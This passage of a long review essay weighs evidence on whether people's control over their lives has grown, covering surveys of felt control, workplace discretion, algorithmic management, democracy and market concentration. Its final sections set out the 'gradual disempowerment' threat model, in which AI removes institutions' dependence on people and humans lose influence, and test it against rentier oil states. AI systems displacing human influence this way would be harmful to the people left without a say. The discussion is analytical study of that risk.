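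The economist Amartya Sen has argued since the 1980s that development should mean an increase in what people are able to do and be. *Global Happiness Is Rising*, published by HumanProgress, a website that collects evidence of progress, similarly concludes from Inglehart's later work that higher incomes, democracy and tolerance have together broadened people's choices. Figures like these are hard to dispute as evidence of wider options, because a child who dies at three loses the chance to make life choices, and a wife who needs her husband's permission to take a job has fewer ways to leave him.

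### American students and outside forces

The best-known evidence against the optimists concerns locus of control, psychologists' term for a person's belief about what determines how their life goes. People with an internal locus think it is mostly their own efforts, while those with an external locus put it down to luck, fate or powerful people. The psychologist Jean Twenge and her colleagues pooled questionnaire scores collected between 1960 and 2002 from 97 samples of American college students and 41 samples of children aged 9 to 14, about 25,000 people in all. In both groups the average score moved towards the external end by about 0.8 of a standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student in 2002 had a more external score than roughly 80% of students in the early 1960s.

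This was a large change, though the year accounted for only 14% of the variation in scores. The growth of higher education might explain some of it, because students in 1960 were a more privileged group, but it would not explain why the children changed too.

A bigger difficulty is that the standard questionnaire for adults mixes personal and political control. One item asks people to choose between the view that an average citizen can influence the government and the view that a few powerful people run the world. An American who lived through Vietnam and Watergate could move from the first answer to the second without feeling any less able to find a job or choose a spouse. The second answer may even be more accurate. The finding is therefore ambiguous evidence about individual control, but it fits the complaint that large institutions have become harder to influence.

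According to the Association for Psychological Science, two other researchers, Kali Trzesniewski and Brent Donnellan, found no relation between generation and locus of control in Monitoring the Future, a survey of American high school seniors that began in 1976. Twenge and a co-author replied in *Birth Cohort Differences in the Monitoring the Future Dataset and Elsewhere* (2010) that problems of measurement and labelling explained the few apparent conflicts with earlier work. Both sides could be right about their own data, because Monitoring the Future cannot detect a shift before 1976.

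More recent years of the same survey give Twenge more support. In *Why the Mental Health of Liberal Girls Sank First and Fastest*, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt analysed her data on eight questions, one of which asks whether something or somebody stops the pupil every time they try to get ahead. Agreement with that statement rose throughout the 2010s among both boys and girls. Haidt had expected the change to be concentrated among liberal girls, and for that one question it seemed to be. Across all eight questions, however, he found a slight but steady drift towards the external end among all pupils since the 1990s. He blames the decline of unsupervised play and, later, smartphones, so even this evidence of lost control does not implicate bureaucracy.

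Among adults, the trend depends on age. Drewelies, Agrigoroaei and colleagues (2018), in *Age Variations in Cohort Differences in the United States*, compared 2,223 Americans surveyed in 1995–96 with the same number surveyed in 2013–14, matched by age and sex. They measured mastery, people's belief that they can do what they set their minds to, separately from constraints, the belief that things beyond their control get in the way. Older people in the later survey felt fewer constraints than people their age had in the earlier one, and the improvement was greatest among women. Younger adults felt more constraints and less mastery than their counterparts in the earlier survey.

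Studies of older Europeans agree with the first half of that result. Drewelies and colleagues cite a comparison in which Berliners in their seventies in 2013–14 felt less controlled by other people than Berliners of that age had in the early 1990s. The difference was a full standard deviation, larger than Twenge's shift and in the opposite direction. *Cohort differences in adult-life trajectories of internal and external control beliefs* (2019) pooled three German studies of people aged 61 to 85 and found that those born later felt more in control and kept that feeling as they aged, while gaps between men and women narrowed.

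Such comparisons alone cannot show whether young Americans feel less control because of when they were born or because of the times they live in. A person's year of birth is the current year minus their age, so the three cannot vary independently. *Beyond Age and Generations* analysed more than two million personality questionnaires and found that conclusions about generations can change dramatically with the assumption a researcher makes to get round this. Either way, in 2014, just after a deep recession had made jobs and money less secure, people in their twenties and thirties felt less in control than people of that age had in 1995.

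### Getting used to little control

Satisfaction may rise because people have learned to expect less, so it does not prove that they have more control. Sen's favourite example is a health survey in Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. About 48% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of widows did, although widows were among the most deprived people in India. The widows had apparently stopped seeing their poor health as something to complain about.

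Gallup's country figures contain similar puzzles. More than 90% of people in Cambodia, Vietnam, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates are satisfied with their freedom, yet all four countries get very low scores from Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties. Greece scores well on those ratings, but only 48% of Greeks are satisfied. Some of the gap arises because Gallup asks about daily life, while Freedom House rates governments. Some people may also be afraid to tell a stranger that they are dissatisfied. Adaptation probably explains part of the gap too, and is close to what Weber feared when he imagined people fitting so comfortably into their shell that they no longer noticed it.

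An optimist can answer that adaptation explains a high level of satisfaction much better than it explains a change. If people got used to whatever freedom they had, satisfaction would not have risen by 54 points in Kosovo or fallen by 22 in Greece. Felt control also seems to drop when real restrictions arrive. *Internal Locus of Control and Sense of Coherence Decrease* reports that in early 2021, during the pandemic, 727 social work students and professionals rated their current sense of internal control at 3.4 on a five-point scale and their sense of it before the pandemic at 4.1. The earlier figure relies on memory, which may have made the past look better, but lockdowns probably made some difference.

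Adaptation can also hide gains, because people who get more freedom come to expect more. This justifies comparing a country with its own past, provided that people there have not become more afraid to answer, but it does not justify ranking Vietnam above Greece.

### Falls in rich countries

Satisfaction in the United States, France, the United Kingdom and Canada averaged close to 90% in 2006. It is now about 75% in the first three, so the share of people who do not say they are satisfied has risen from roughly one in ten to one in four. A world median can rise despite such declines. For example, if satisfaction in five countries went from 45%, 60%, 70%, 90% and 92% to 80%, 81%, 85%, 75% and 78% respectively, the median would rise from 70% to 80% even though the two countries that started highest had each fallen by about 15 points. The median also gives every country the same weight, so India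 counts only as much as Montenegro.

In the United States, women and people under 50 account for most of the recent decline, a pattern that Gallup did not find in the other three countries. The age difference matches what Drewelies and colleagues found among younger Americans.

The countries where satisfaction fell had big companies and government departments long before 2006, when nine people in ten were satisfied, so these falls do little to support critics of large institutions. The Nordic countries, whose public sectors are among the largest anywhere, still combine high satisfaction with high scores from Freedom House. If institutions caused the decline, it must have been through something that changed after 2006, such as how they treat people, and not through their size.

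Optimists can offer money as an alternative explanation. Gallup found that people's satisfaction with their freedom is closely related to how they feel about their household finances, and Greece had a severe debt crisis during the period. Comparison with others may also matter. One study in *Personal Relative Deprivation and Locus of Control* found that people who felt worse off than others like them also felt more constrained, though they were no less confident in their own abilities once the researchers controlled for that feeling of constraint. Just seeing more of how richer people live could make someone feel more constrained.

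The explanation based on comparison would make some of the decline a matter of perception, while the one based on money would make it a real loss of control. For example, a couple in their thirties who can no longer afford to rent a flat where they work have lost control over something that matters to them, even though the cause is economic.

### Options that institutions provide

Large institutions have helped raise life expectancy by 27 years since 1950. Health ministries ran vaccination campaigns, drug companies made the vaccines, and schools taught parents to read the instructions. Inglehart and Ponarin, in *Happiness and Democracy, 1972-2008*, add that democratic institutions give people more choice in politics, speech and travel. On this evidence, many of the things that increased individual control came from large institutions, and anyone who thinks these institutions have reduced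 it on the whole has to account for that.

Institutions can also withdraw what they provide, which is a worry for the optimists. An unemployed Australian in 2016 had options that a destitute person in 1900 lacked, but those options depended on a fortnightly payment that the government department could later demand back by letter.

Optimists usually reply that people have always depended on something. The labourer of 1800 relied on the harvest and his landlord's goodwill, and a wife relied on her husband's. They argue that a legal right to a pension is more secure than any of these because a pensioner can take the government to court. This seems right for most people most of the time. Deanna Amato's case against Robodebt supports it, although the scheme had been running for four years by then.

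Evidence from the countries with the biggest gains partly supports both sides. Eastern Europeans had lived under states that planned the economy and decided who could travel abroad, a degree of bureaucratic control about as extensive as any in history. Critics can reasonably attribute some of the region's recovery to the removal of that control. But the communist governments had fallen more than 15 years before Gallup's series began, and satisfaction was still only 49% in 2009. It later rose as incomes grew, although every country in the region still had ministries and tax offices and several belonged to the European Union, itself a large bureaucracy. *Freedom Rising* describes a similarly mixed record over a longer period, arguing that the invention of states brought thousands of years of growing oppression and that the trend reversed only recently.

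### More options without more say

Almost everything in the case for growing control concerns options or felt control, two of the five senses of the word. Shorter working hours give an employee more free evenings, but her manager may dictate every minute of the day. (Surveys of autonomy at work and of democracy measure say more directly, and they need separate treatment.)

The optimists' best reply comes from Welzel, who argues in *The Role of Ordinary People in Democratization* that ordinary people can put effective pressure on elites once they acquire resources and start to value self-expression. Having more options therefore gives people more say. Workers with savings can afford to strike, and people who can read can organise a petition and find out whether the government has kept its promise. Women's rights are a long-term example, since women who gained schooling and wages went on to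 win the vote and change the marriage laws.

The last twenty years fit the theory less well. Incomes, schooling and satisfaction with the freedom to choose rose in most of the world, but Freedom House recorded a steady decline in political rights and civil liberties. China has become much richer without allowing its citizens to choose their rulers. Welzel could answer that the process takes generations and suffers reversals, and the history of Europe between 1848 and 1989 would support him. It is hard to say how long a reversal the theory can accommodate, but if Vietnam and China are still one-party states when the grandchildren of today's factory workers have retired, it will be hard to argue that wealth brings people a say.

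## Measures of say at work, in politics and in markets

Direct measures of people's say make it easier to judge whether richer people end up with more of it. Researchers have asked employees how much they decide about their own work, counted the people who can vote a government out, and calculated how much of the economy the largest companies own. These figures support critics of large institutions more than the figures on life expectancy and schooling do, but institutions did not cause every loss of say.

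### Deciding how to do one's job

In the Skills and Employment Survey, a series of interviews with workers across Britain, employees rate how much influence they personally have over how hard they work, which tasks they do, how they do them and what quality standards they work to. The researchers average each person's four answers and count the person as having high "task discretion" if the average rounds to "a great deal". *What is Happening to Participation at Work?*, by Gallie, Felstead and colleagues, reports that 44% of employees aged 20 to 60 had high task discretion in 2012 and 34% in 2024. In 1992 the figure was 62%, according to an article by Duncan Gallie for the IPA, a British organisation that promotes employee involvement.

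The fall is far too large to be sampling error, since the researchers interviewed about 3,900 people in 1992 and 2,800 in 2024. But "high" is a demanding standard. An employee meets it if she has a great deal of influence over three of the four matters and a fair amount over the fourth. If two of her answers change from "a great deal" to "a fair amount", she no longer meets it, though she still has at least a fair amount of influence over all four. The other 66% of employees in 2024 were therefore not all powerless.

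Inanc, Felstead and colleagues, in *Job Control in Britain*, found that task discretion fell sharply in the 1990s and was then stable from 2001 to 2012. About 18 of the 28 percentage points of decline had therefore happened by 2001, before smartphones were common. The decline is odd because British jobs were becoming more skilled at the time, and employers usually give skilled staff more freedom.

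Managers do not appear to have shifted decisions from individuals to teams. More people work in teams, 62% in 2024 compared with 43% in 2001, but the share of employees in a team with real influence over its tasks fell from 22% in 2017 to 15% in 2024. Formal consultation has also spread, yet employees report less influence. In 2024, 74% said that management held meetings where they could express their views, but only 28% said they had much influence over decisions that affected their work, down from 37% in 2001.

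Employees who have influence seem to value it. Gallie and colleagues found that about 70% of those with a lot of influence over organisational decisions were very or completely satisfied with their jobs, compared with 38% of the rest. Influence may not be the cause, because better employers may offer both influence and good pay.

Nobody has settled why task discretion fell, and Gallie has called for an urgent investigation of employers' policies. One possible cause is tighter outside control over how people do their jobs, as happened in English primary schools. Teachers who had planned their own reading lessons in 1992 had to follow a national timetable after the government introduced a daily "literacy hour" in 1998. It came with guidance on how to divide the 60 minutes, and inspectors checked how teachers were doing. Trade unions might have resisted such changes, but their membership fell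 from about a third of British employees in the mid-1990s to just over a fifth.

A loss of discretion can also benefit other people. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (2009), Alex Haynes and colleagues introduced a 19-item checklist in eight hospitals around the world. Deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. The study had no control group, so the checklist may not account for the whole fall, but patients would probably accept surgeons having slightly less freedom if it made surgery safer. Figures on task discretion include the surgeon's loss of freedom but not the benefit to patients.

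### Hours and methods in the European Union

Results for the European Union are more mixed. Eurofound's *European Working Conditions Survey 2024*, based on 36,644 interviews in 35 countries, found that workers had more opportunity to use and develop their skills than in 2010, but were less able to influence how their workplace organised its work or to apply their own ideas. The survey's "skills and discretion" index still rose. It includes training and the use of skills, so it can rise even when workers have less say.

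The survey also covers whether people can choose the order, method and speed of their tasks, which is closer to the British measure. The 2024 survey used a different answer scale, so its results are not comparable with those from earlier years. It is unclear whether the rest of Europe has had a decline like Britain's.

Employees have gained more control over their working hours. According to Eurofound's *Trends in job quality*, the share who can adapt their hours within limits rose from 16% in 2010 to 22% in 2024, and fewer people have trouble taking an hour off for a family matter. A parent with a sick child may care more about this flexibility than about being consulted on next year's targets. But employers still set the hours of about six in ten employees, with no room for change.

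### Software as a manager

In algorithmic management, a computer program does part of a manager's job, such as assigning tasks, setting hours or monitoring performance. Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) found that a program monitors 19% of EU employees, allocates tasks to 18% and sets the hours of 10%. Algorithmic management is most common in finance, information technology and transport. Digital Watch's *Most EU workers now rely on digital tools and AI* describes a larger survey by the European Commission, which put the share of workers under algorithmic management at about a quarter. The practice is most extensive among people who find work through online platforms. WageIndicator's *Algorithmic control shapes platform work* (2026) describes a survey of these workers in which three-quarters reported constant tracking of their time and half reported surveillance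 of their screens.

Employees under algorithmic management report more pressure and strain. Eurofound interviewed each person only once, so its data cannot show whether the software caused the strain or whether employers install it in jobs that were already stressful. Employees seem to mind software that monitors them more than software that assigns their tasks. Performance monitoring was associated with greater exhaustion and made the effects of an already stressful job worse. Automated task allocation made those effects neither better nor worse, and automated scheduling may have eased them slightly.

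Software is unlikely to be the main reason for the recent fall in workers' discretion in Britain. If it were, it should be common in the jobs where discretion fell most. Between 2017 and 2024, the fall was sharpest among associate professionals, carers and sales staff. In the EU, algorithmic management is common among technicians, who overlap with associate professionals, but service and sales workers report relatively little of it. The pattern in Britain may be different.

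Employers set the hours of six in ten EU employees with no room for change, while software sets the hours of one in ten. Most employees without control over their hours therefore lost it to a human manager or never had it, so scheduling software does not always replace a better arrangement.

### The number of people in democracies

The long-run political trend looks excellent up to about 2016 and poor since then. The figures come from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project at the University of Gothenburg that asks thousands of experts to rate countries' political institutions. V-Dem counts a country as a democracy if its people can choose the government in free and fair multiparty elections, with enough freedom of speech and association to make the choice meaningful.

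| Year | People living in democracies | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 55 million | 3% |
| 1950 | 430 million | 17% |
| 2016 | 3.9 billion | 52% |
| 2025 | 2.2 billion | 26% |

The first two counts come from Our World in Data's *200 years ago, everyone lacked democratic rights* (2021) and the third from its *The world has recently become less democratic* (2022). The early counts overstate how many people had democratic rights, because they include everyone in a democratic country, even those who could not vote. Switzerland counts as a democracy from 1849, although Swiss women could not vote in national elections until 1971. The improvement over the twentieth century was therefore greater than the table shows.

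The recent fall depends heavily on how a few large countries are classified. V-Dem reclassified India as an autocracy from 2017, but the Lexical Index, another well-known dataset, still treats it as a democracy. If V-Dem did the same, the share for 2025 would be about 44% instead of 26%. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) places Indonesia and Mexico just below the line between democracies and autocracies, and counting them as democracies too would bring the share close to half.

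Scores on a continuous scale, which don't need a cutoff between categories, have also fallen. V-Dem's liberal democracy score covers courts, legislatures and civil liberties as well as elections. Its average across countries is 10% below its 2012 peak. Weighted by population, the average is 30% below its 2003 peak and back to its 1978 level. V-Dem's rating of the United States fell from liberal democracy to electoral democracy in 2025.

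Some political scientists suspect the experts have become gloomier. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked at facts that need little judgement, such as how often governments lose elections, and found hardly any worldwide decline in democracy. V-Dem's defenders answer that a modern autocrat can hold elections on schedule and still close newspapers and intimidate judges. Such tactics are hard to count, so the dispute is hard to settle. But none of the main ways of measuring democracy shows India's holding steady, and both sides agree that the world is much more democratic than in 1900.

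### Whether people feel they have a say

Many people in democracies do not feel that they have a say in government. In late 2023 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, surveyed nearly 60,000 people in 30 countries. About 30% thought that their political system let people like them have a say in what the government does. Among those who thought so, 69% trusted their national government, compared with 22% of those who did not.

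The figure had been about the same in 2021, and two surveys so close together cannot show a long-term trend. American data go back further. According to the American National Election Studies, about three in ten Americans in the 1950s agreed that "People like me don't have any say about what the government does", and more than four in ten did by the late 1970s. Agreement rose even though the Voting Rights Act of 1965 had given millions of black southerners a vote they could actually use. Vietnam and Watergate probably had more to do with the rise than any change in the size of government departments.

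Since one voter among millions hardly ever decides an election, a better test is whether governments do what most people want.

### Whose preferences become American policy

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tried to test this in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They collected 1,779 poll questions from between 1981 and 2002, each asking whether people favoured a particular change in national policy. For each question they estimated support among people with middle incomes and among the affluent, meaning those at the 90th percentile of income, and recorded which powerful interest groups were for or against the change. Then they checked whether the government made the change within four years.

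Gilens and Page found that support among middle-income Americans predicted policy quite well when considered alone, but had almost no effect once they also accounted for affluent support and interest groups. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that moving from the lowest to the highest support turns certain failure into certain adoption, middle-income support scored 0.03, interest groups 0.56 and affluent support 0.76. Newspapers reported the findings as evidence that America was an oligarchy.

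The main objection is that the middle and the affluent usually want the same thing, which makes it hard to tell statistically which group the government is listening to. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reanalysed the same data and found that majorities of both groups agreed on 1,594 questions, or 90%. On the remaining 185, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. With so few cases, the margin of error is about seven points either way, so the result is compatible with no advantage for the rich. Omar Bashir had argued in 2015 that the original method could miss middle-class influence.

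Gilens and Page replied that many of the 185 disagreements were slight. If 52% of the affluent and 48% of the middle favour a bill, their majorities are on opposite sides but the groups hardly differ, so whether it passes is weak evidence of who has power. They maintained that the affluent do better when the two groups are further apart. They also argued that people who get what they want only because richer people want it too have no influence of their own. This applies Pettit's point about the tenant with a kind landlord to policy. The argument has some merit, but a voter who wanted a law and got it has still done better than one who didn't get it.

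The finding about interest groups has attracted less criticism, and it matters more for an argument about institutions. Business groups had nearly twice the effect of groups with a mass membership, such as unions and the pensioners' organisation AARP, and the policies they supported were not generally the ones average citizens wanted. This supports Kuipers's claim that companies help write the rules that restrain them. But the study does not show that ordinary Americans have lost influence, because it treats 1981 to 2002 as a single period and does not measure their influence before then.

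### Bigger companies and more shops

*100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (2024), by Spencer Kwon, Yueran Ma and Kaspar Zimmermann, has the best long-run evidence on company size. Using a century of American tax statistics, it finds that the largest 1% of corporations owned about 70% of all corporate assets in the early 1930s and 97% in 2018. The share of the largest 0.1% rose from 47% to 88%.

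These percentages overstate the change somewhat, because the number of US corporations has grown from roughly half a million in the 1930s to about six million now, most of them tiny. The top 1% then was about 5,000 companies, close to the 6,000 or so in the top 0.1% now. Between those two groups, the share rose from 70% to 88%, which is still a large increase, but one that describes thousands of companies rather than a few giants.

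The share of American private-sector workers at firms with at least 500 employees also rose, from a little under half around 1990 to about 54% in 2021, according to the Census Bureau.

National concentration is a poor measure of the choice that any one customer has. In a country of 100 equally sized towns, each with a single grocery owned by a local family, the three largest grocers together have 3% of the market. If three chains then open a shop in every town and all the family groceries close, the top three firms have the whole national market, but each shopper can choose between three shops instead of one.

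Esteban Rossi-Hansberg, Pierre-Daniel Sarte and Nicholas Trachter argued in *Diverging Trends in National and Local Concentration* (2021) that concentration had risen nationally but fallen locally since 1990. Dominic Smith and Sergio Ocampo disagreed, at least for retail. Using census records of what each American shop sells, they found that local concentration had risen almost in parallel with national concentration. If Smith and Ocampo are right, shoppers have lost some alternatives close to home, though many can now also buy online.

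Large companies can also charge less. Emek Basker's *Selling a Cheaper Mousetrap* (2005) found that when Walmart opened in an American city, the city's average prices for products such as shampoo and toothpaste eventually fell by about 7 to 13%. Sharat Ganapati's *Growing Oligopolies, Prices, Output, and Productivity* (2021) compared American industries over four decades and found that the ones that became more concentrated tended to produce more without raising prices faster than others.

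Whether concentration harms customers depends on whether another firm could enter the market and win them over. This is difficult with hospitals, because a new hospital is much harder to open than a grocery and a patient having a heart attack cannot shop around. Zack Cooper and colleagues found in *The Price Ain't Right?* (2019) that American hospitals with no nearby competitor charged private insurers about 12% more than those with at least four.

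Even where prices fall, customers may lose a different kind of influence. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (Albert Hirschman, 1970) distinguishes between leaving an organisation and complaining to it. The family grocer's customers could hardly leave, but they could tell the owner to stock a different bread. Shoppers in the town with three chains can leave easily, but they can't easily complain to the person who chooses the bread, who works hundreds of miles away. If all three chains stock the same bread, leaving won't get them a different one either. North could have chosen another airline for his next flight to Cape Town, but this would have helped him only if its software handled a late ticket better.

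### How far size and procedure are to blame

The clearest evidence that size itself reduces people's sense of influence comes from Denmark, which merged most of its municipalities in 2007 and cut their number from 271 to 98. Some were already large enough and stayed as they were. *Jurisdiction Size and Local Democracy* (Lassen and Serritzlew, 2011) compared residents of merged and unmerged municipalities before and after the reform, and found that living in a larger municipality made people feel noticeably less able to understand and take part in local politics. The central government had imposed the reform, so the result probably doesn't just reflect what kind of people choose to live in small places.

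Size has a different effect at work, where about 85% of employees in European workplaces with more than 250 staff have a trade union, works council or similar body to represent them, compared with 25% in workplaces with fewer than ten, according to Eurofound. Staff in a tiny firm can talk to the owner directly, but if the owner ignores them they have nobody else to turn to. Working for an employer makes a bigger difference than the employer's size. About 76% of self-employed Europeans have complete control over their working hours, compared with only 6% of employees. Independent farmers and craftsmen therefore probably lost control over their working day in the long shift to wage labour.

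A shift of jobs to larger companies cannot easily explain the recent fall in British task discretion. Companies with 250 or more employees provided about 40% of private-sector jobs in the United Kingdom in both 2012 and 2024, yet the share of employees with high discretion fell by ten percentage points. Changes in how employers manage people, such as tighter procedures, are a more likely cause. This is an inference, because the surveys record how much say employees have but not which rule or manager reduced it.

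American companies seem to have grown largely because of technology. Kwon and colleagues found that concentration rose most in industries that invested more heavily in research and information technology. Such investment favours large firms, because a program that manages one shop's stock can manage the stock of a thousand shops for little extra money.

Procedure is mostly not to blame for the decline of democracy. Nord and colleagues list 44 countries that are becoming more autocratic. Governments have stepped up media censorship in 32 of them and are repressing civil society in 30. In the United States, the sharpest fall in 2025 was in the legislature's ability to restrain the president. In these cases, identifiable leaders have been bypassing courts, parliaments and election rules, the kind of impersonal procedures that Weber's critics complain about.

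## Whether institutions would still serve people they no longer need

Even a ruler who bypasses courts and parliament needs people to grow food, run the railways, pay taxes and serve in the army. If enough of them stopped, the government would fall, so it has a reason to keep them fed and fairly content. Companies have a similar reason to treat workers and customers tolerably well. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that much of what institutions do for people depends on this need, and that AI could remove it.

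David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and one of the paper's co-authors, told the podcast 80,000 Hours in August 2025 that people could lose control even if every AI were aligned, by which he meant that it faithfully followed its operator's goals. For example, an airline's AI could do exactly what the airline wanted and still leave a family stranded at Heathrow.

### The argument in four premises

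The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work, taxes, military service and compliance.
2. AI removes that dependence by doing the same things better or more cheaply.
3. The votes, purchases and laws through which people influence institutions then weaken too.
4. Failures in one system make the others worse, so society does not correct them.

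If all four are true, people could permanently lose their influence without anyone planning it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that the loss is permanent only if people have no realistic way to get their influence back. Depending on AI is not enough to make it permanent, because people can delegate decisions and still change the instructions, just as the woman can dismiss her accountant.

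The first premise describes implicit alignment, the tendency of an institution to serve people because it needs their work, taxes or cooperation. This requires no goodwill. A government that wants more revenue has a reason to build schools, because educated workers earn more and pay more tax. Duvenaud points out that even North Korea's government has to feed its farmers and soldiers. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he says. He thinks being needed also protects people's freedom. In his account, Canada's public health officials would have liked longer lockdowns during the pandemic, but the government had to let people out because the economy could not run without them.

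Many economists would question the second premise. Even if machines were better at everything, employers could still gain by leaving people the jobs where the machines' lead was smallest, just as a lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him. Duvenaud accepts this in principle but thinks the trouble of employing people could outweigh the value of what they produce. Businesses would not want to hire 12-year-olds even at a dollar an hour, and he expects letting a human perform surgery will one day seem as irresponsible as letting a child do it. The economists' argument also shows only that people could find work at some wage, which might be too low to live on.

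People could become less important to a government without becoming any poorer. Suppose an economy produces an income of 100, of which workers earn 60 and owners 40, and the government takes 30% from both. Workers then provide 18 of the government's 30 in revenue. If AI makes the economy ten times as large while workers still earn 60, they still pay 18, but the government collects 300, so their share of its revenue falls from 60% to 6%. A general strike would then cost the government 6% of its revenue, whereas before it would have cost at least 60%, and probably far more because the machines would have stood idle.

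The same figures illustrate why people's purchases would have less influence on businesses. Consumers do about two-thirds of the spending in the American economy, so businesses have to care what they want. In the example, workers' income falls from 60% of the total to 6%, and businesses would have more to gain from supplying the owners or the machines than workers. Duvenaud expects some firms to keep making films and songs to suit human tastes, but as a small niche in an economy where machines mostly deal with one another. Voters could also lose influence, because politicians who promised to protect jobs would find that slowing automation put their country behind its rivals.

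*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how people could eventually lack the expertise to challenge decisions that they still have the formal right to overturn. An institution that considers human judgement slow and expensive bypasses it. People then get less practice at judging, which gives the institution more reason to bypass them again.

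The fourth premise is that these losses can reinforce one another. People who have lost their wages have less money for campaigns, newspapers and lawyers, while companies with few employees have more money for lobbying. Under that pressure, a government may redistribute less income, which leaves people with even less to spend. Culture can add to the problem if people come to believe that AI systems deserve the resources. OpenAI tried to retire its model GPT-4o in August 2025 but backed down after an outcry from users who had formed intense relationships with the model. Duvenaud does not count this as disempowerment, because the users got what they wanted, but he expects more people to campaign on behalf of AIs.

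All this could happen while people live in luxury, in which case their disempowerment would be relative. Duvenaud thinks absolute disempowerment could come later, once the machine economy had grown so much that land or energy became scarce. A family living on an acre might then look "criminally decadent", because the same acre could run millions of artificial minds. He compares this with property taxes today, which push elderly people out of large houses to make room for families. He admits that he has no decisive argument that people would eventually lose even a small share, and this last stage is the most speculative part of the case.

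### Governments that live on oil

Oil-rich countries come closest to a real test of the first premise. A rentier state gets most of its revenue from a resource such as oil instead of from taxing its people's work, so it needs their work less. Kulveit and colleagues use such states as a warning, and so does *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use. *Position* argues that governments living on revenue from AI would lose their reason to look after citizens, so they should pass the tax soon. However, the tax could itself help to turn the government into a rentier unless the money went straight to citizens. The paper also claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Venezuela has become very poor, but Saudi Arabia and Oman are high-income countries with free schools and hospitals for their citizens. Saudi citizens do lack a say in how their country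 is run.

Researchers have long disputed whether oil is the reason many oil-rich countries lack democracy. A country may have been undemocratic before anyone found oil there, so comparing oil countries with others at a single moment can mislead. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore followed countries over time, with data going back to 1800, and found no sign that oil or minerals held democracy back. They thought that only eight of the 53 countries that relied on natural resources might have suffered politically.

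Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and objected to that count. Most of the 53 countries had become more democratic, but so had most of the world, so judging the effect of oil requires comparing them with countries that had little oil. Between 1940 and 1980 the two groups became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980 the countries with little oil became democratic more than twice as often, or five times as often if "oil-rich" means producing at least $500 worth of oil per person a year.

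Andersen and Ross attribute the change to who received the money. Until the 1970s, a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Oil revenue helped autocrats keep taxes low and reward their supporters only after governments nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept terms that favoured the state. If this is right, the comparison with AI depends on who collects the profits. AI companies that paid little tax would not create a rentier state, though they might create other problems.

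Later work mostly supports Ross, with qualifications. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, pooled existing studies and found that oil was linked to less democracy. The link was more than trivial but varied a good deal between regions. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* compared each of 12 countries that had an oil shock with a weighted blend of countries that had a similar history but no shock. Most of the 12 ended up less democratic than their blend, but the shock did not harm democracy in those that had been highly democratic beforehand. This fits Norway, Duvenaud's example of a country that handled oil wealth well.

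The question is still open. Brooks and Kurtz (2022), in *Oil "Rents" and Political Development*, criticize researchers for usually measuring the price of oil instead of the profit on it. A barrel that sells for $60 brings a government far more spare money if it costs $10 to produce than if it costs $50. Swenson and Schmoll, in *Ballots over Barrels*, find that politics in Guyana has continued much as before, even though its small population recently gained an enormous amount of oil. This is an early result, since production began only at the end of 2019.

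Oil money probably helps existing autocrats stay in power, but there is much less evidence that it ruins established democracies. That is fairly reassuring for Norway or Canada in an age of AI, but much less so for a country already drifting towards autocracy. Kulveit and colleagues, however, have a more extreme case in mind. A ruler funded by oil still needs people to be soldiers, police officers and clerks, and AI might replace them as well.

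### Being needed and being free

An older objection to the first premise is that people can be badly needed and still be treated horribly. American plantation owners in 1800 depended completely on the people they enslaved. This gave the owners a reason to keep them alive, but also to stop them from leaving. Being needed helps people mainly when they can refuse to work or go elsewhere, so implicit alignment depends on bargaining power as well as usefulness.

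Duvenaud's historical evidence has a similar limitation. He cites political scientist Allan Dafoe's account that Prussia began educating its population in the 1700s because armies with muskets needed large numbers of trained men. The elite disliked the idea but had to compete. This is good evidence that military need can produce schools, but weaker evidence that need produces democracy, because Prussians could not choose their government until 1918.

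Pensioners raise the opposite problem, because governments serve them although they no longer work. Britain usually raises its state pension each year by the highest of inflation, average wage growth and 2.5%. A defender of the third premise can answer that workers pay for these pensions and expect to draw one later, so a government that cut them would anger people it still needs. That is probably part of the explanation, but another part is that pensioners vote in large numbers. If votes can protect people whose work nobody needs, the premise is doubtful.

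But unemployed people can vote too, and Robodebt still sent false debts to hundreds of thousands of people on benefits. So a government can treat people it doesn't need well or badly, depending partly on how much sympathy they get, how many of them there are and how organised they are. The treatment of pensioners or unemployed people doesn't show what would happen if governments didn't need most adults, because pensions and unemployment benefits both rely on a majority who work.

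Other critics reject the premise because they doubt that institutions ever served people well. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* pointed out that a society that was never well aligned has less to lose. Duvenaud concedes much of this. He says that people already have very little control over their governments, even in the West, and that Western governments have treated people well for two or three centuries because free, educated citizens made their countries richer. Gilens and Page's findings about American policy are compatible with this, since middle-income Americans often got the policies they wanted but apparently had little influence of their own. People who are well served without being in control have little to protect them when the reason for serving them disappears.

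### Who would own the machines

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) is the most direct challenge to the second and third premises. Davidson accepts that people may stop earning wages, but argues that if AI systems earn nothing for themselves, all the income will go to their human owners. Even if AIs were paid, copying them would be so cheap that competition would push their wages down to roughly the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. People with money would still decide which films and songs sold.

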